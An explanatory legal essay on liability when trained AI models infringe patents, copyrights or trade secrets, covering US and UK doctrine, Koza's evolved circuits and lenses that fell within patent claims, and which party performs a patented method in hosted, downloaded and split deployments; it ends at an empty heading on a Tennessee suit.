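# Who is liable when a trained AI model learns to infringe a patent, copyright or trade secret

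## Three rights and why independent learning matters differently to each

A trained AI model can infringe three kinds of intellectual property rights: patents, which cover inventions; copyright, which covers writings, music, pictures and software; and trade secrets, which cover confidential business information. A model may carry out a patented process, print a page of a novel or disclose a competitor's formula, even though nobody who built it planned that or knew it could. Someone may still be liable, and who that is depends largely on which right is at stake and how the model acquired the protected material. Most of the litigation so far is American, and American law treats the three rights quite differently.

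### How a model comes to do things nobody programmed

An ordinary program sorts jobs by deadline because a programmer wrote an instruction to do so. If the sorting infringes somebody's right, the infringement can be traced to a line of code and the person who wrote it. A trained model also runs on code, but that code does little more than arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine what the model does.

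Training sets a model's weights. The developer of a language model starts with nearly random weights, feeds in a passage of text and has the model give a probability to every possible next word. The lower the probability of the word that actually came next, the larger the error, L. Software then calculates how steeply the error rises as each weight w increases, and adjusts the weight in the opposite direction. The new value is w − η(∂L/∂w), where η is a small step size. The developer repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. Later rounds often replace the next-word score with a reward for results, such as code that passes its tests.

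Developers choose the data, the structure of the model and the score. They do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, and they usually cannot find it by reading the weights. Suppose a developer rewards a model for making files smaller. The model may settle on a compression routine that no engineer at the company has seen but that another firm has patented. The patent scholar Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, cautions that machine learning systems find only what people design them to find, within statistical limits that people specify. Much of the argument about liability is over whether a company that chose the goal, but not the method, is answerable for the method the model finds.

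The developer is the company that trains a model and supplies it as a service or a download. A deployer is a business that runs the model in its own product or operations, such as a bank with a chatbot or a factory that lets a model plan production. The user is the person or firm that gives the model a task and receives the output. One company can be all three, as when a developer's engineers write code with their own model. Who does the computing depends on how the model is supplied. A hosted service usually runs on machines that the developer owns or rents. A business that has downloaded the weights runs them itself, and the developer may never learn of it.

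### What each right covers

A patent is a time-limited right to exclude others from an invention. In the United States, the invention must be a process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter, and it must be new, useful and not obvious. In return, the inventor must disclose the invention fully enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so patents are public and developers can train models on them. The right generally lasts 20 years from filing. The claims, which are the numbered sentences at the end of the patent, define what it covers. A method claim covers a series of steps. An invented example is a method of compressing sensor readings by (a) grouping them by sensor, (b) replacing each reading with its difference from the one before, and (c) giving the most common differences the shortest codes. Someone who does (a) and (c) but not (b) does not infringe.

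Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section, anyone who makes, uses, offers to sell, sells or imports a patented invention without authority during the patent's term infringes the patent. Using a method means performing its steps. The patent owner must prove that the defendant did one of these things, but not what the defendant knew or intended. Justice Alito wrote in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) that a direct infringer's "knowledge or intent is irrelevant", and the Court took the same position in *Commil USA, LLC v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2015). Lawyers call this strict liability, although Oswald (2017), in *The "Strict Liability" of Direct Patent Infringement*, objects that no US patent act contains the phrase.

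Independent invention is therefore no defence. The closest thing to one is a narrow exception for prior commercial use in the U.S. Code (2018). The defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it used the method commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the patent's effective filing date or a qualifying earlier disclosure. It also cannot have derived the method from the patent owner. A company whose model learned a method last month would not qualify if the patent was applied for in 2019.

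Copyright is a right to control copying and certain other uses of a work of authorship. Under the U.S. Code's *Copyrights* title, the work must be original and fixed in a tangible medium. The House committee report on the statute explains that originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or esthetic merit. Copyright protects expression, never an idea, procedure, process or method of operation. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression* also excludes facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Suppose a textbook explains the sensor-compression method, and a model learns the method from the book. If the model carries out the method, the book's copyright owner has no claim, but the patent owner may have one. If the model instead prints the chapter, the copyright owner may sue.

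A copyright owner must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts commonly infer it from access to the work and close similarity between the two works. The owner does not have to prove intent. In 1976 a federal judge held that George Harrison had infringed the song "He's So Fine" in writing "My Sweet Lord", even though the judge thought the copying was subconscious. Without copying, however, there is no infringement, even if the two works are identical. In a classic 1936 illustration, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but by some magic composed it anew would be an author with his own copyright.

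The U.S. Code defines a trade secret in its *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, which also provides for civil suits. Business, scientific or technical information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term. The wrong is misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty.

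Trade secret law takes state of mind into account. Someone who acquires a secret second-hand is liable only if they know or have reason to know that it was obtained by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence. The law expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from improper means. The Judicial Council of California's pattern jury instruction, *Improper Means of Acquiring Trade Secret* (2024), gives a longer list of innocent sources, including a licence from the owner, observation of public use, and published literature, which includes the Internet.

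The Supreme Court's decision in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974) shows how trade secrets and patents differ on independent discovery. Harshaw, a company that began research on synthetic crystals for detecting radiation in 1949, spent more than $1 million before it grew a 17-inch crystal in 1966. Bicron, a rival that former Harshaw employees formed or joined, started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. The lower courts found that the employees had taken secret processes with them, which trade secret law forbids. If strangers had developed the same processes independently, Harshaw would have had no trade secret claim against them. A valid patent on the processes would have let Harshaw stop even those strangers, because patent protection, Chief Justice Burger wrote, goes "not only to copying" but "also to independent creation".

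| Right | What the owner must prove | Defendant's state of mind | Independent arrival at the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Unauthorized making, use, sale, offer or import; for a method claim, performance of every step | Irrelevant to direct infringement | No defence |
| Copyright | Ownership, and copying of original expression | Irrelevant to direct infringement | A complete answer, because there was no copying |
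| Trade secret | A genuine secret, and its misappropriation | Counts: what the defendant knew or had reason to know | Lawful |

### Found, recalled or supplied

Suppose a model in a factory starts compressing sensor data by the three steps of the invented claim. It may have found the steps on its own, through trial and reward, with no description of the method in its training data. It may have recalled them because the patent or an engineer's article was in the training data and affected the weights. (Researchers call it memorization when weights encode particular data so strongly that the model can reproduce them.) Or somebody may have supplied the steps during use, for instance an employee who pasted a supplier's confidential manual into the prompt.

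Only the unaided find is independent, because independence means that the protected thing played no part in producing the result. A text that the model recalls from training did play a part, since training adjusted the weights to make that text more probable. The causal link remains even if nobody at the developer read the text or wanted the model to retain it, just as it remained despite Harrison's forgetting. Supply in use is a clearer case, because the manual is in the prompt and the model works from it.

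However, a defendant whose model did not learn independently may still avoid liability for copyright infringement or trade secret misappropriation. A copyright defendant may plead fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. A trade secret defendant may show that the information was freely available online and so was not secret, or that the owner had licensed it. An employee who gives a model his employer's formula with permission has done nothing wrong. By contrast, anyone who performs a patented method infringes the patent whether the model found the steps independently, recalled them or took them from a prompt.

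In practice, it will often be hard to tell whether a model found something or recalled it. A model trained on much of the public web has seen a great deal that is close to any given invention, and it might assemble a method from a dozen half-relevant papers without ever having seen the patent. Human engineers do the same. Copyright does not prevent this. According to a committee report reprinted in the U.S. Code, it leaves others free to use the ideas and information in a work. If independence meant never having learned from other people, no model or engineer would qualify. The workable test is whether the protected text or the secret itself reached the model.

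### Who can be the defendant

Direct infringement is doing the forbidden act oneself. Secondary liability is liability for someone else's infringement. The Congressional Research Service explains that in patent law it grew out of the tort rule that people who aid and abet a wrong are liable for it. The patent statute covers two kinds of secondary liability. Inducement is actively encouraging another to infringe. Contributory infringement is selling a material component of the invention, knowing that it is specially made for infringing use and has no other substantial use.

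A defendant's knowledge is irrelevant to direct patent infringement but decisive for inducement. In *Global-Tech*, the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha copied a patented deep fryer and sold its copies to American companies, which resold them. Those companies could infringe without having heard of the patent. Pentalpha was liable for inducing their sales only because a jury could find that it had deliberately avoided learning of the patent, which the Court treated as equivalent to knowledge.

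The Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability twice in 2026. Harness IP's *Fat Chance that Hikma's Skinny Label and Statements Will Induce Infringement* gives the three requirements for inducement that the Court listed in *Hikma v. Amarin*, a drug-patent case: direct infringement by a third party, the inducer's knowledge that the acts infringe, and active steps to encourage them. Cooley's *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026) explains that a company does not induce infringement merely because recipients could read its statements as instructions to infringe. In the copyright case *Cox v. Sony*, the Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the copyright owner must show that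 the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Trade secret law has less need for a separate doctrine of secondary liability, because its definition of misappropriation already covers people who use a secret with reason to know that it came through someone else's wrongdoing.

Liability for inducing or contributing to infringement requires a direct infringer, and the model cannot be one. The patent statute applies to "whoever" infringes and the trade secret statute to a "person". The general definitions at the start of the US Code extend both words to companies and partnerships as well as individuals, but not to software. Suing a model would also achieve little, because it owns nothing with which to pay damages, and somebody would have to alter it or switch it off to comply with an injunction.

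Burk argues that a person who starts an AI system can still infringe, no matter how surprising the output, because AI systems do not train themselves or turn themselves on. The argument compares AI systems to living things, as in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), where a farmer grew patented soybeans from seed he had bought at a grain elevator and argued that the beans had copied themselves. A unanimous Supreme Court rejected what Justice Kagan called "the blame-the-bean defense" because the farmer had planted and tended the crop.

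The comparison is persuasive on whether some person or company is responsible, but much less so on which one. Bowman did everything on his own farm, whereas separate businesses may train, run and prompt a model. Burk would hold the operator responsible. A 2016 post from Stanford Law School instead placed liability on the designer, and would have varied it with the quality of the model's built-in safety mechanism. Neither choice can be right in every case, because performing a method, copying a text and disclosing a secret are different acts, and different companies may have done them in any given case.

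## Evidence that learning systems arrive at patented designs

Well before today's language models, researchers had good evidence that a computer can arrive at a patented invention that nobody showed it. Most of that evidence comes from John Koza, a Stanford computer scientist who began working in the 1980s on genetic programming, a way of evolving designs by trial and selection. Koza's group repeatedly gave the software a problem that a patent had already solved, withheld the solution, and compared the result with the patent. Developers train language models differently, but in both methods people decide how to score results and the computer searches for ways to score well.

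### How a search arrived at Campbell's filter

In 1917 George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph patented an electrical filter, a circuit that lets some frequencies through and blocks others. Eight decades later, Koza, Bennett and colleagues, in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, described runs that set a computer a filter problem. The circuit had to pass signals below 1,000 hertz and suppress signals above 2,000 hertz, using only coils and capacitors. Each run went as follows:

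1. The software generated 640,000 random programs. Each program was a set of building instructions that turned a plain piece of wire into a circuit, for example by inserting a coil or splitting the wire into parallel branches.
2. A simulator calculated how each circuit would behave, and the software scored the circuit on how far its output was from the target.
3. The software selected programs to be parents, favouring those with better scores.
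4. It produced a new generation from them by crossover, which swaps a piece of one program for a piece of another, and by mutation, which changes a piece at random.
5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 with the new generation until a circuit met the requirements.

Each circuit's score was F = Σ Wᵢdᵢ, summed over 101 test frequencies, and a lower score was better. Here dᵢ is the gap in volts between the actual and the ideal output at frequency i, and Wᵢ is 1 for a tolerable gap and 10 for a larger one. The formula has no term for the circuit's shape. Gaps at frequencies between 1,000 and 2,000 hertz did not count. Below 1,000 hertz, the ideal output was 1 volt and the tolerance was 0.03 volts, so an output of 0.98 volts at 500 hertz added 0.02 to the score, and an output of 0.90 volts added 10 × 0.10 = 1.

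*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) shows the best circuit from the first random generation of a filter-design run, which had a single capacitor connecting the signal line to ground. By generation 32, one run had produced a circuit that met the requirements at all 101 frequencies. It was a ladder of seven rungs, each with a coil along the line and a capacitor from the line to ground. The researchers had supplied none of the mathematics that engineers use to design filters. The simulator could calculate what a given circuit would do, but it did not indicate which circuit to build.

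Campbell's second claim, reproduced on Google Patents' *Electric wave-filter* page, covers a line of several sections, each with a capacitor and a coil, one in series with the line and the other across it. The evolved ladder has that structure, and Koza states that it infringes the patent. The claim also requires the parts to have "precomputed values" that depend on the limits of the frequency range, and a defendant might have contested the word "precomputed". The values in the evolved circuit came from random variation and scoring. They depended on the frequency limits because the score did, but nobody computed them from a formula in advance.

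The researchers narrowed the search by allowing only coils and capacitors, the parts Campbell also used. This supports Burk's caution that such systems find things only within limits that people specify. But coils and capacitors can be connected in a great many ways, and nobody directed the software towards a ladder.

### How often the designs infringed

By the end of 2003, Koza had listed 21 results that related to earlier patents. By his group's own assessment, 11 of them infringed a patent and 10 did the same job as a patented invention without infringing. Six of the 21 related to circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and only one of those infringed.

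A later study, *Automated Re-Invention of Six Patented Optical Lens Systems using Genetic Programming* (Koza, Al-Sakran and Jones, 2005), covered lenses instead of circuits, using six eyepieces patented between 1940 and 2000. Each generation had about 75,000 programs, which placed lens surfaces one after another and set the curvature, spacing and type of glass. Software then traced rays of light through each design to score it. The runs did not start from an existing design or a fixed number of lenses.

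The design goals, however, came from the patents. The goals in one patent, issued in 2000, were a field of view wider than 55 degrees, distortion below 6% and fewer than six lenses. The run produced a five-lens eyepiece with a 65-degree field and 5.78% distortion, but its layout differed from the patented one. Another run produced an eyepiece that matched the wide field of view of a six-lens design patented in 1985, but it used ten lenses.

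The design that infringed came from a run aimed at a telescope eyepiece that Robert Tackaberry and Robert Muller patented in 1958. It fell outside the first claim of their patent because the curvature of one surface was slightly outside the claimed range. But it fell within the broader first claim of an older patent, granted to Albert Konig in 1940, of which the 1958 eyepiece was a special case. Koza and colleagues compared the design with Konig's claim phrase by phrase. The claim requires, for instance, that the gaps between the three lens groups add up to no more than a third of the focal length, and in the evolved design they add up to about a tenth. The software had no information about the wording of either claim.

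The results divide as follows, by the researchers' own judgement:

| Patents that the runs were compared with | Results | Infringing | Same function, not infringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth-century inventions on the 2003 list | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Lens systems patented from 1940 to 2000 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Koza concluded in 2010 that most of the results that duplicated a patented function were novel solutions and did not infringe. This is accurate by a narrow margin, since 15 of the 27 results did not infringe and 12 did. The majority depends on the two groups of six, in which one in six results infringed. That rate does not hold generally, because two-thirds of the 15 older results infringed.

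According to Koza, the rate is low in the two later groups because a patent usually covers one solution among many. Nothing steers the search toward the solution a human inventor chose, and the score leaves out much of what that inventor considered. The breadth of the claims probably also explains part of the higher rate among the older patents. Campbell's second claim covers a basic arrangement that many good filters share, so a search for a good filter is likely to produce one that the claim covers. A search is much less likely to produce a design covered by a claim to one particular combination of parts.

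The researchers could also steer the search away from a patent. Koza, Bennett and Stiffelman (1999), in *Genetic Programming as a Darwinian Invention Machine*, first had the software reinvent Campbell's filter. They then added a penalty to the score for designs with the key characteristics of that filter, and obtained a technically equivalent filter without them. A company could use the same approach to avoid a competitor's patent, but only if it knew of the patent and could describe its key features in a score.

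### What "infringed" means in these studies

No court ruled on any of these designs. The researchers did their own comparisons with the patents, with no opposing party to dispute their reading of a claim, so their findings are weaker evidence of infringement than a judgment would be. But they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of infringing designs, because they counted a result as "human-competitive" whether it infringed a patent or matched its function in a new way.

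Many of the patents had also expired long before the runs, and nobody can infringe an expired patent. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) reports that until shortly before its publication, the method had produced only inventions that duplicated or infringed patents filed between 1917 and 1974. One match did involve a recent patent, issued in 2001 for a circuit by Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb of Infineon Technologies. But designing a lens in a simulator is different from making, using or selling one, so "infringed" in these studies is best read as "fell within the claims".

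Legal writers have sometimes made this evidence sound stronger than it is. In *Is 35 U.S.C. § 295 the Key to the AI Black Box?*, Rao and Gholz (2018) cite Koza's 2010 review for at least 29 instances in which AI "duplicated expired patents or infringed existing ones". The review does contain 29 results, but it does not separate expired patents from existing ones, and it counts designs that infringed together with designs that matched a patented function without infringing. Rao and Gholz also do not mention that the researchers judged infringement themselves, so a lawyer could easily assume that courts had.

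The figures are also a poor basis for predicting how often AI systems will infringe, because Koza's group chose problems that it knew a patent had solved. An engineer who asks an AI system for a better way to store sensor readings may be working in a field full of patents or in one with none. The results show that unaided search can reach patented designs and did so repeatedly, but they do not give the rate for ordinary engineering work.

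Nearly all of Koza's matches were physical structures such as circuits, lenses and controllers. A model can also carry out a patented method itself, which raises the separate question of who has performed the steps. Rao and Gholz give no actual case, but they imagine a medical system that discovers a patented way of reaching a diagnosis and uses it without the developer or the user knowing.

### Coding models and Richardson's argument

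Koza's runs started from random programs, with no library of earlier filters or lenses, so when a design matched a patent, the researchers could rule out recall. That is rarely possible with a current language model, because its training data may include the patent itself or articles and programs that describe the same invention.

A fairer test would use patents that became public after the model's training data ended. Researchers would give the model only the problem, as Koza did, and compare its answers with the patents' claims. The model might still have learned the idea from its training data, because an inventor may have described it in a talk or released it in a product before the patent appeared.

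Such tests have not yet confirmed the argument that coding models will increase infringement. In *Ignore All Previous Instructions, Infringe this Patent*, Kent Richardson, the chief executive of Richardson Oliver Insights, makes the argument from his experience of patent disputes. He observes that companies have often avoided infringing strong patents because they never built the better version of their product. One client was accused of infringement based on a video in which its own engineers explained, step by step, how they had implemented a feature. When Richardson asked what the company had actually built, the engineers admitted that they had planned the feature but never built it.

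Richardson argues that coding tools weaken this accidental protection because a product manager with a rough specification can now produce a working first version. More of the good ideas get built, and some of them fall within patent claims. Richardson also argues that patents are a large collection of carefully written solutions to technical problems, so a model that has learned from them will sometimes suggest something a patent covers when asked for "a better way to do X".

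Coding tools that let a company ship more features raise its chance of matching a patent, even if the model has never processed one. Suppose each new feature has a probability p of falling within somebody's live patent, independently of the others. The chance of at least one match among n features is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a figure invented for illustration, a company that ships 20 features a year has an 18% chance of at least one match. If coding tools let it ship 200, the chance rises to 87%. Training the model on patents would add to this risk only if it raised p.

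Richardson does not measure p, before or after the arrival of coding models. The article cites no data for its two charts, which show infringement risk rising since 2020, and gives no evidence about any model's training data to support its statement that a coding assistant "has read every patent". Richardson also has a commercial interest in the subject, as the head of a firm with clients in patent disputes. The argument about volume is still sound as long as p does not fall much, and Koza's results give some reason to think that p is above zero even without training on patents.

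However, when features are quick to implement, patents are also easier to avoid. Ten of the twelve designs in Koza's two later groups did the patented job without infringing, and a team that learns of a patent can ask a coding model for alternatives as quickly as it asked for the original feature. This helps only once somebody has noticed the problem, so Richardson advises companies to be ready to remove features and to record what problem each one solved, who proposed it and whether an AI tool contributed materially to it.

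## Who performs a patented method when a model carries out the steps

Koza's software only produced designs, but a model that plans deliveries or compresses files may carry out a patented method every time it runs. Knowledge is irrelevant to direct infringement under section 271(a) of the US patent statute, so liability depends on who performed the steps.

### The single-performer rule

Sometimes two businesses together perform every step of a patented method, but neither performs them all. The leading case is *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc.*, which the full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, decided in 2015. Akamai had the rights to a patented method of delivering web content through a network of servers. Limelight ran a rival network and performed some of the steps. According to Banner Witcoff's *Akamai v. Limelight*, Limelight's customers performed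 the others: tagging the content to be delivered and serving their own web pages. In 2010 a three-judge panel had found no infringement, because Limelight had not performed the whole method and its customers' steps did not count as its own.

The full court disagreed in 2015. IPBiz's *En banc CAFC finds that Limelight directly infringed* (2015) reproduces the rule: all the steps must be "performed by or attributable to a single entity". One party answers for another's steps if it directs or controls them, or if the two form a joint enterprise. Direction or control covers three situations:

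- The other party is its agent.
- It has contracted with the other party to perform the steps.
- It makes some benefit conditional on the other party's performing the steps, and also establishes how or when they happen.

The third situation was new, and Hunton's *Akamai Techs Inc. v. Limelight Networks Inc. Federal Circuit En Banc Decision* describes the ruling as an expansion of liability. Limelight's customers could not use its service without tagging and serving their content, and Limelight told them how. Limelight objected that the same is true of nearly every online service. Its customers had no obligation to tag anything, and they served their pages from any machines they chose. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the test stands.

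A joint enterprise requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal right of control. A customer who clicks to accept a developer's standard terms has no equal right of control, so joint enterprise will seldom apply to AI services.

A model does not perform a patented method merely by having stored weights that would let it carry out the steps, or by describing the steps in answer to a question. If an engineer reads the answer and runs the process in a factory, the factory's owner performs the method. If a coding model writes a program that contains the steps, whoever runs the program performs them. That may be the developer, if the model tests its code on the developer's machines, or the customer who installs the program.

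### A route planner that learns the method

Watson's *A Mind of Its Own* presents a hypothetical in which someone holds a patent on a method of finding the fastest route to a destination from traffic patterns, satellite data and road conditions. Company A creates an AI system and sells it to Company B. Company B feeds the system those three kinds of data and directs it to get better at finding the fastest route. The system happens to arrive at the patented method.

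Watson concludes that B infringes, because the system performed every step under B's control. That is right, and it doesn't depend on the tests in *Akamai*. B's computers did the work for B's business, just as a lathe in its workshop would have. In the simplest of four set-ups, where the deployer runs the model on its own servers, the deployer is the direct infringer.

Watson calls A the "controlling party" and B the "agent", which makes the example look harder than it is. These labels would point to A as the infringer, because in agency law an agent acts on behalf of a principal and subject to the principal's control. But B bought the system, runs it for its own purposes and takes no orders from A. In a variation, B tells the system to perform the first two steps and the system works out the rest. Watson treats this as a case of one entity performing steps under a contract with another,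 but the system is not an entity that B could contract with, and all the steps still run on B's machines.

Watson also makes a mistake about added steps in a footnote to a second example, on weather forecasting. She writes that a system which adds steps to a patented method, or changes any of them, does not infringe. But most method claims introduce their steps with "comprising", which courts read as "including at least these", so a route planner that performs every claimed step and then compares fuel prices along the way still infringes. Extra steps would normally take it outside the claim only if the claim said "consisting of", which is much less common.

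Judge Dyk (2010), in *SiRF Technology, Inc. v. International Trade Commission*, considered two "comprising" claims that covered ways of sending satellite data to GPS receivers. Other companies had to forward the data and users had to download it, but the claims mentioned neither act, so neither prevented a finding of infringement. Watson's argument about changed steps is stronger, but a court may still find infringement under the doctrine of equivalents if the substitute differs only insubstantially from the claimed step.

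The error matters for learned methods because nobody trims them to match a patent claim, and they may well contain operations that the inventor never thought of. A company could wrongly treat those extra operations as a defence to infringement.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Now suppose A hosts the route planner on its own servers, and B's drivers type in a destination and send it over the internet. A's servers gather the data, weigh it and choose the route. *SiRF* is the closest precedent.

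SiRF made GPS chips and ran a service that helped them find satellites faster. Once a day, its server predicted the satellites' orbits from past data and saved the predictions in files. The files passed through the servers of SiRF's customers, who made GPS devices, to the chips in those devices. SiRF argued that it could not have performed the whole method, since a customer had to forward each file and a user had to connect the device and switch the feature on. Judge Dyk compared this to a claim that includes placing a telephone call, which the caller performs even though the call has to pass through a switched network. SiRF's chip and software performed the steps inside the device automatically, and neither the device makers nor the users could change how. The court held that SiRF performed every step itself.

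On that reasoning, a developer that hosts a model is the direct infringer when the model carries out a patented method on the developer's machines. The user's request only starts the process, as switching on the GPS feature did in SiRF's case. The developer might reply that SiRF had programmed its chip to perform the steps, whereas nobody programmed the route planner to do anything in particular. This difference is real, but it should not help the developer much. SiRF's programming connected the company to steps that took place inside other people's devices, while a developer that hosts its model is already connected to the steps because they take place on machines it runs.

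The customer could also be liable. Under *Akamai*, steps can be attributed to a party that contracts with another to perform them, and Limelight warned that patent owners could use the new rule to hold customers responsible for what their supplier did. A customer that specified the method in its contract would risk liability, but one that asked only for the fastest route probably would not, since it left the choice of steps to the developer.

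When users download a model's weights and run it themselves, their own computers carry out the steps, so they are the direct infringers, even though they may know less about the model than anyone else involved. Whether the developer has also infringed depends on how far *SiRF* extends. The Federal Circuit confined it in *Ericsson v. D-Link* (2014), a case about Wi-Fi patents. All the steps of the method at issue took place on finished products that other people controlled, and the court refused to treat D-Link as a direct infringer merely for selling products capable of performing the method. It had already held in *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008) that selling software with instructions for a patented method does not directly infringe the method claim.

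A developer that only publishes weights therefore does not directly infringe a method claim when strangers run them, though it may be liable for inducing their infringement, which requires knowledge. But developers also run their own models. If a developer trained the route planner by having it plan a million trips on recorded data and rewarding the fast ones, the planner may have carried out the patented method many times on the developer's computers before anyone downloaded it. Testing counts as use. In *Embrex v. Service Engineering* (2000), the Federal Circuit held that a company infringed a patented method of vaccinating chicks in the egg when it ran tests with its machine. Simulating a furnace does not carry out a claimed step of heating one, but a claim to processing data may cover processing done in training.

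### Steps split between user and service

In the fourth set-up, some steps of the method run on the service and others happen at the user's end. For example, a patent might claim (a) recording a car's speed, (b) combining that speed with reports from other cars and (c) selecting a route. The user's phone would do (a), and the developer's servers would do (b) and (c).

If the developer's own app records the speed automatically, *SiRF* favours treating the developer as performing all three steps. The chips in that case were also in other people's possession, but the court treated what they and SiRF's servers did together as SiRF's performance.

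If the user has to do something deliberately, such as uploading a speed log, the answer depends on *Akamai*. A developer that returns no route without the log, and sets the log's format and timing, closely resembles Limelight. Even a mild condition can be enough. In *Travel Sentry v. Tropp* (2017), the Federal Circuit held that a jury could attribute US airport screeners' unlocking of suitcases to the company that supplied the master keys, even though the screeners' agency faced no penalty if it stopped using them.

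Suppose instead that the user writes a script that records the speed and sends it with a question the developer would have answered anyway. Neither party performs every step, and neither is legally responsible for the other's steps. No one directly infringes the patent, so no one can be liable for inducing infringement.

Learned behaviour makes the test harder to apply. Halfway through a task, an AI agent may ask its user to run a command or fetch a file, even if no contract or manual mentions that request. A patent owner would argue that the developer's product made its help conditional on the step and told the user how to do it. The developer would answer that it did not establish the manner or timing of the step, because it did not know that the model would ask for it. Under *Akamai*, attribution depends on the facts of each case, and direct infringement requires no knowledge, so the patent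 owner has the better argument if the model makes the same request of every user. A request made once, to one user, is weak evidence that the developer directed the step.

| Set-up | Where the steps happen | Likely direct infringer of a method claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer runs the model on its own servers | Deployer's machines | Deployer |
| Developer runs the model as a service | Developer's machines | Developer |
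| User downloads the weights | User's machines | User; the developer only for its own training and test runs |
| Steps split between user and service | Both | Developer, if its software does the user's part automatically or if it directs or controls the user; otherwise nobody |

### Steps abroad and claims to systems

The table assumes that every machine is in the United States. In *NTP v. Research In Motion* (2005), the owner of patents on wireless email sued the maker of the BlackBerry, whose messages passed through a relay in Canada. The Federal Circuit held that a person uses a method within the United States only if every step takes place there, so one step in Canada was enough to defeat the method claims. The same problem could have arisen in *SiRF*, where one witness testified at trial that most of the servers were in Britain and India. The trade commission relied instead on earlier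 testimony that they were in the United States. Dyk noted that SiRF could ask the commission to change its import ban if the servers were now abroad.

A developer that answers requests from the US at a data centre in Ireland may therefore escape a US method claim. The statute has a separate rule for importing products made abroad by a patented process, but the court in *NTP* confirmed that this rule does not cover information, so it does not cover a recommended route.

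Unlike a method claim, a system claim covers equipment. It might cover "a server and a mobile device, configured to" do what the route planner does. In *NTP* the court held that people use a system in the place where they control it and benefit from it. BlackBerry owners did both in the United States, so the relay's location in Canada did not prevent infringement of the system claims. *Centillion v. Qwest* (2011) applied similar reasoning to a billing service that ran partly on the provider's computers and partly on the customer's. The customer "used" the whole system by putting it to work, even though the provider ran most of it. With hosted AI, the developer performs the method, but a customer who sends a request may be the one who uses the system, so the infringer can depend on the type of claim.

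System claims can also cover software that never runs. In *Finjan v. Secure Computing* (2010), the defendants sold security products with the accused functions locked. The Federal Circuit upheld infringement of the system claims because the code was already in the products when they were sold. It reversed on the method claims because the patent owner had shown only that the methods were performed in Germany. Whether an ability latent in model weights counts as code that is "already there" is an open question that matters to anyone who distributes weights. Unlike a locked function, which an engineer can locate, a learned ability may appear only under the right prompt, and not reliably.

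### What narrows the exposure

Courts would find many of the patents that a model might infringe by accident invalid. Section 101 of the Patent Act limits what can be patented, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), courts have struck down many software claims as abstract ideas. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit considered patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. It held that a patent is not eligible if it only applies generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without improving the machine learning itself.

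Watson's route-planning patent might fail as well. In *Electric Power Group v. Alstom* (2016), the same court held that collecting information, analysing it and displaying the result is an abstract idea, and a route planner does roughly that. The GPS claims in *SiRF* survived an eligibility challenge because the claimed methods could not be performed without a GPS receiver, but that ruling came four years before *Alice*. Patents on methods with physical effects, such as curing rubber or controlling a furnace, are generally more likely to survive. A company therefore faces more risk from a learned method when its model runs machinery than when its model sorts data.

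A defendant can also argue that the patent is invalid because the method was already known or was obvious. Burk explains why a method is not obvious merely because a computer found it in an afternoon. The test is whether a person of ordinary skill would have found the claimed solution obvious when the inventor applied for the patent. Nearly anyone might have expected trying thousands of options to produce some solution, but that does not make the particular one obvious. The model's success is even weaker evidence of obviousness if the model was trained years later, perhaps on articles that discuss the patent.

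The prior commercial use defence in section 273 will rarely help, because the use must normally predate the patent filing by at least a year. A deployer whose planner has used the method since 2020 could in principle rely on it against a patent filed in 2022. It would have to show what the model was doing in 2020, of which there may be no record, and that later retraining had not replaced the method with another. The defence is also personal, so a business that downloads the same model in 2026 cannot rely on it, whereas a judgment that the patent is invalid benefits everyone.

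### The British rule

Under section 60(1)(b) of the UK's Patents Act 1977, a person who uses a patented process in the United Kingdom without consent infringes the patent, even unknowingly. US law doesn't require knowledge either, so a deployer whose model carries out a patented method is liable in both countries. Under the same UK provision, offering a process for use in the UK infringes only if the person offering it knows, or it would be obvious to a reasonable person, that using it there without consent would infringe. A developer that markets a model in Britain without any idea what the model has learned is not liable for the offer.

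British law is more lenient in other respects. It exempts private, non-commercial use, so someone who plans a holiday route with downloaded weights would not infringe. US law has no such general exemption. The British prior-use defence requires good-faith use, or serious preparations for it, before the patent's priority date, without the extra year that US law requires. British courts have been stricter about foreign servers. In *Illumina v. Premaitha* (2017), the High Court held that sending data to Taiwan for computer analysis did not take a prenatal blood test outside a British patent, because the process was in substance still used in Britain. A US court that applied *NTP* would ask where each step took place.

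### The Tennessee suit over Claude Code

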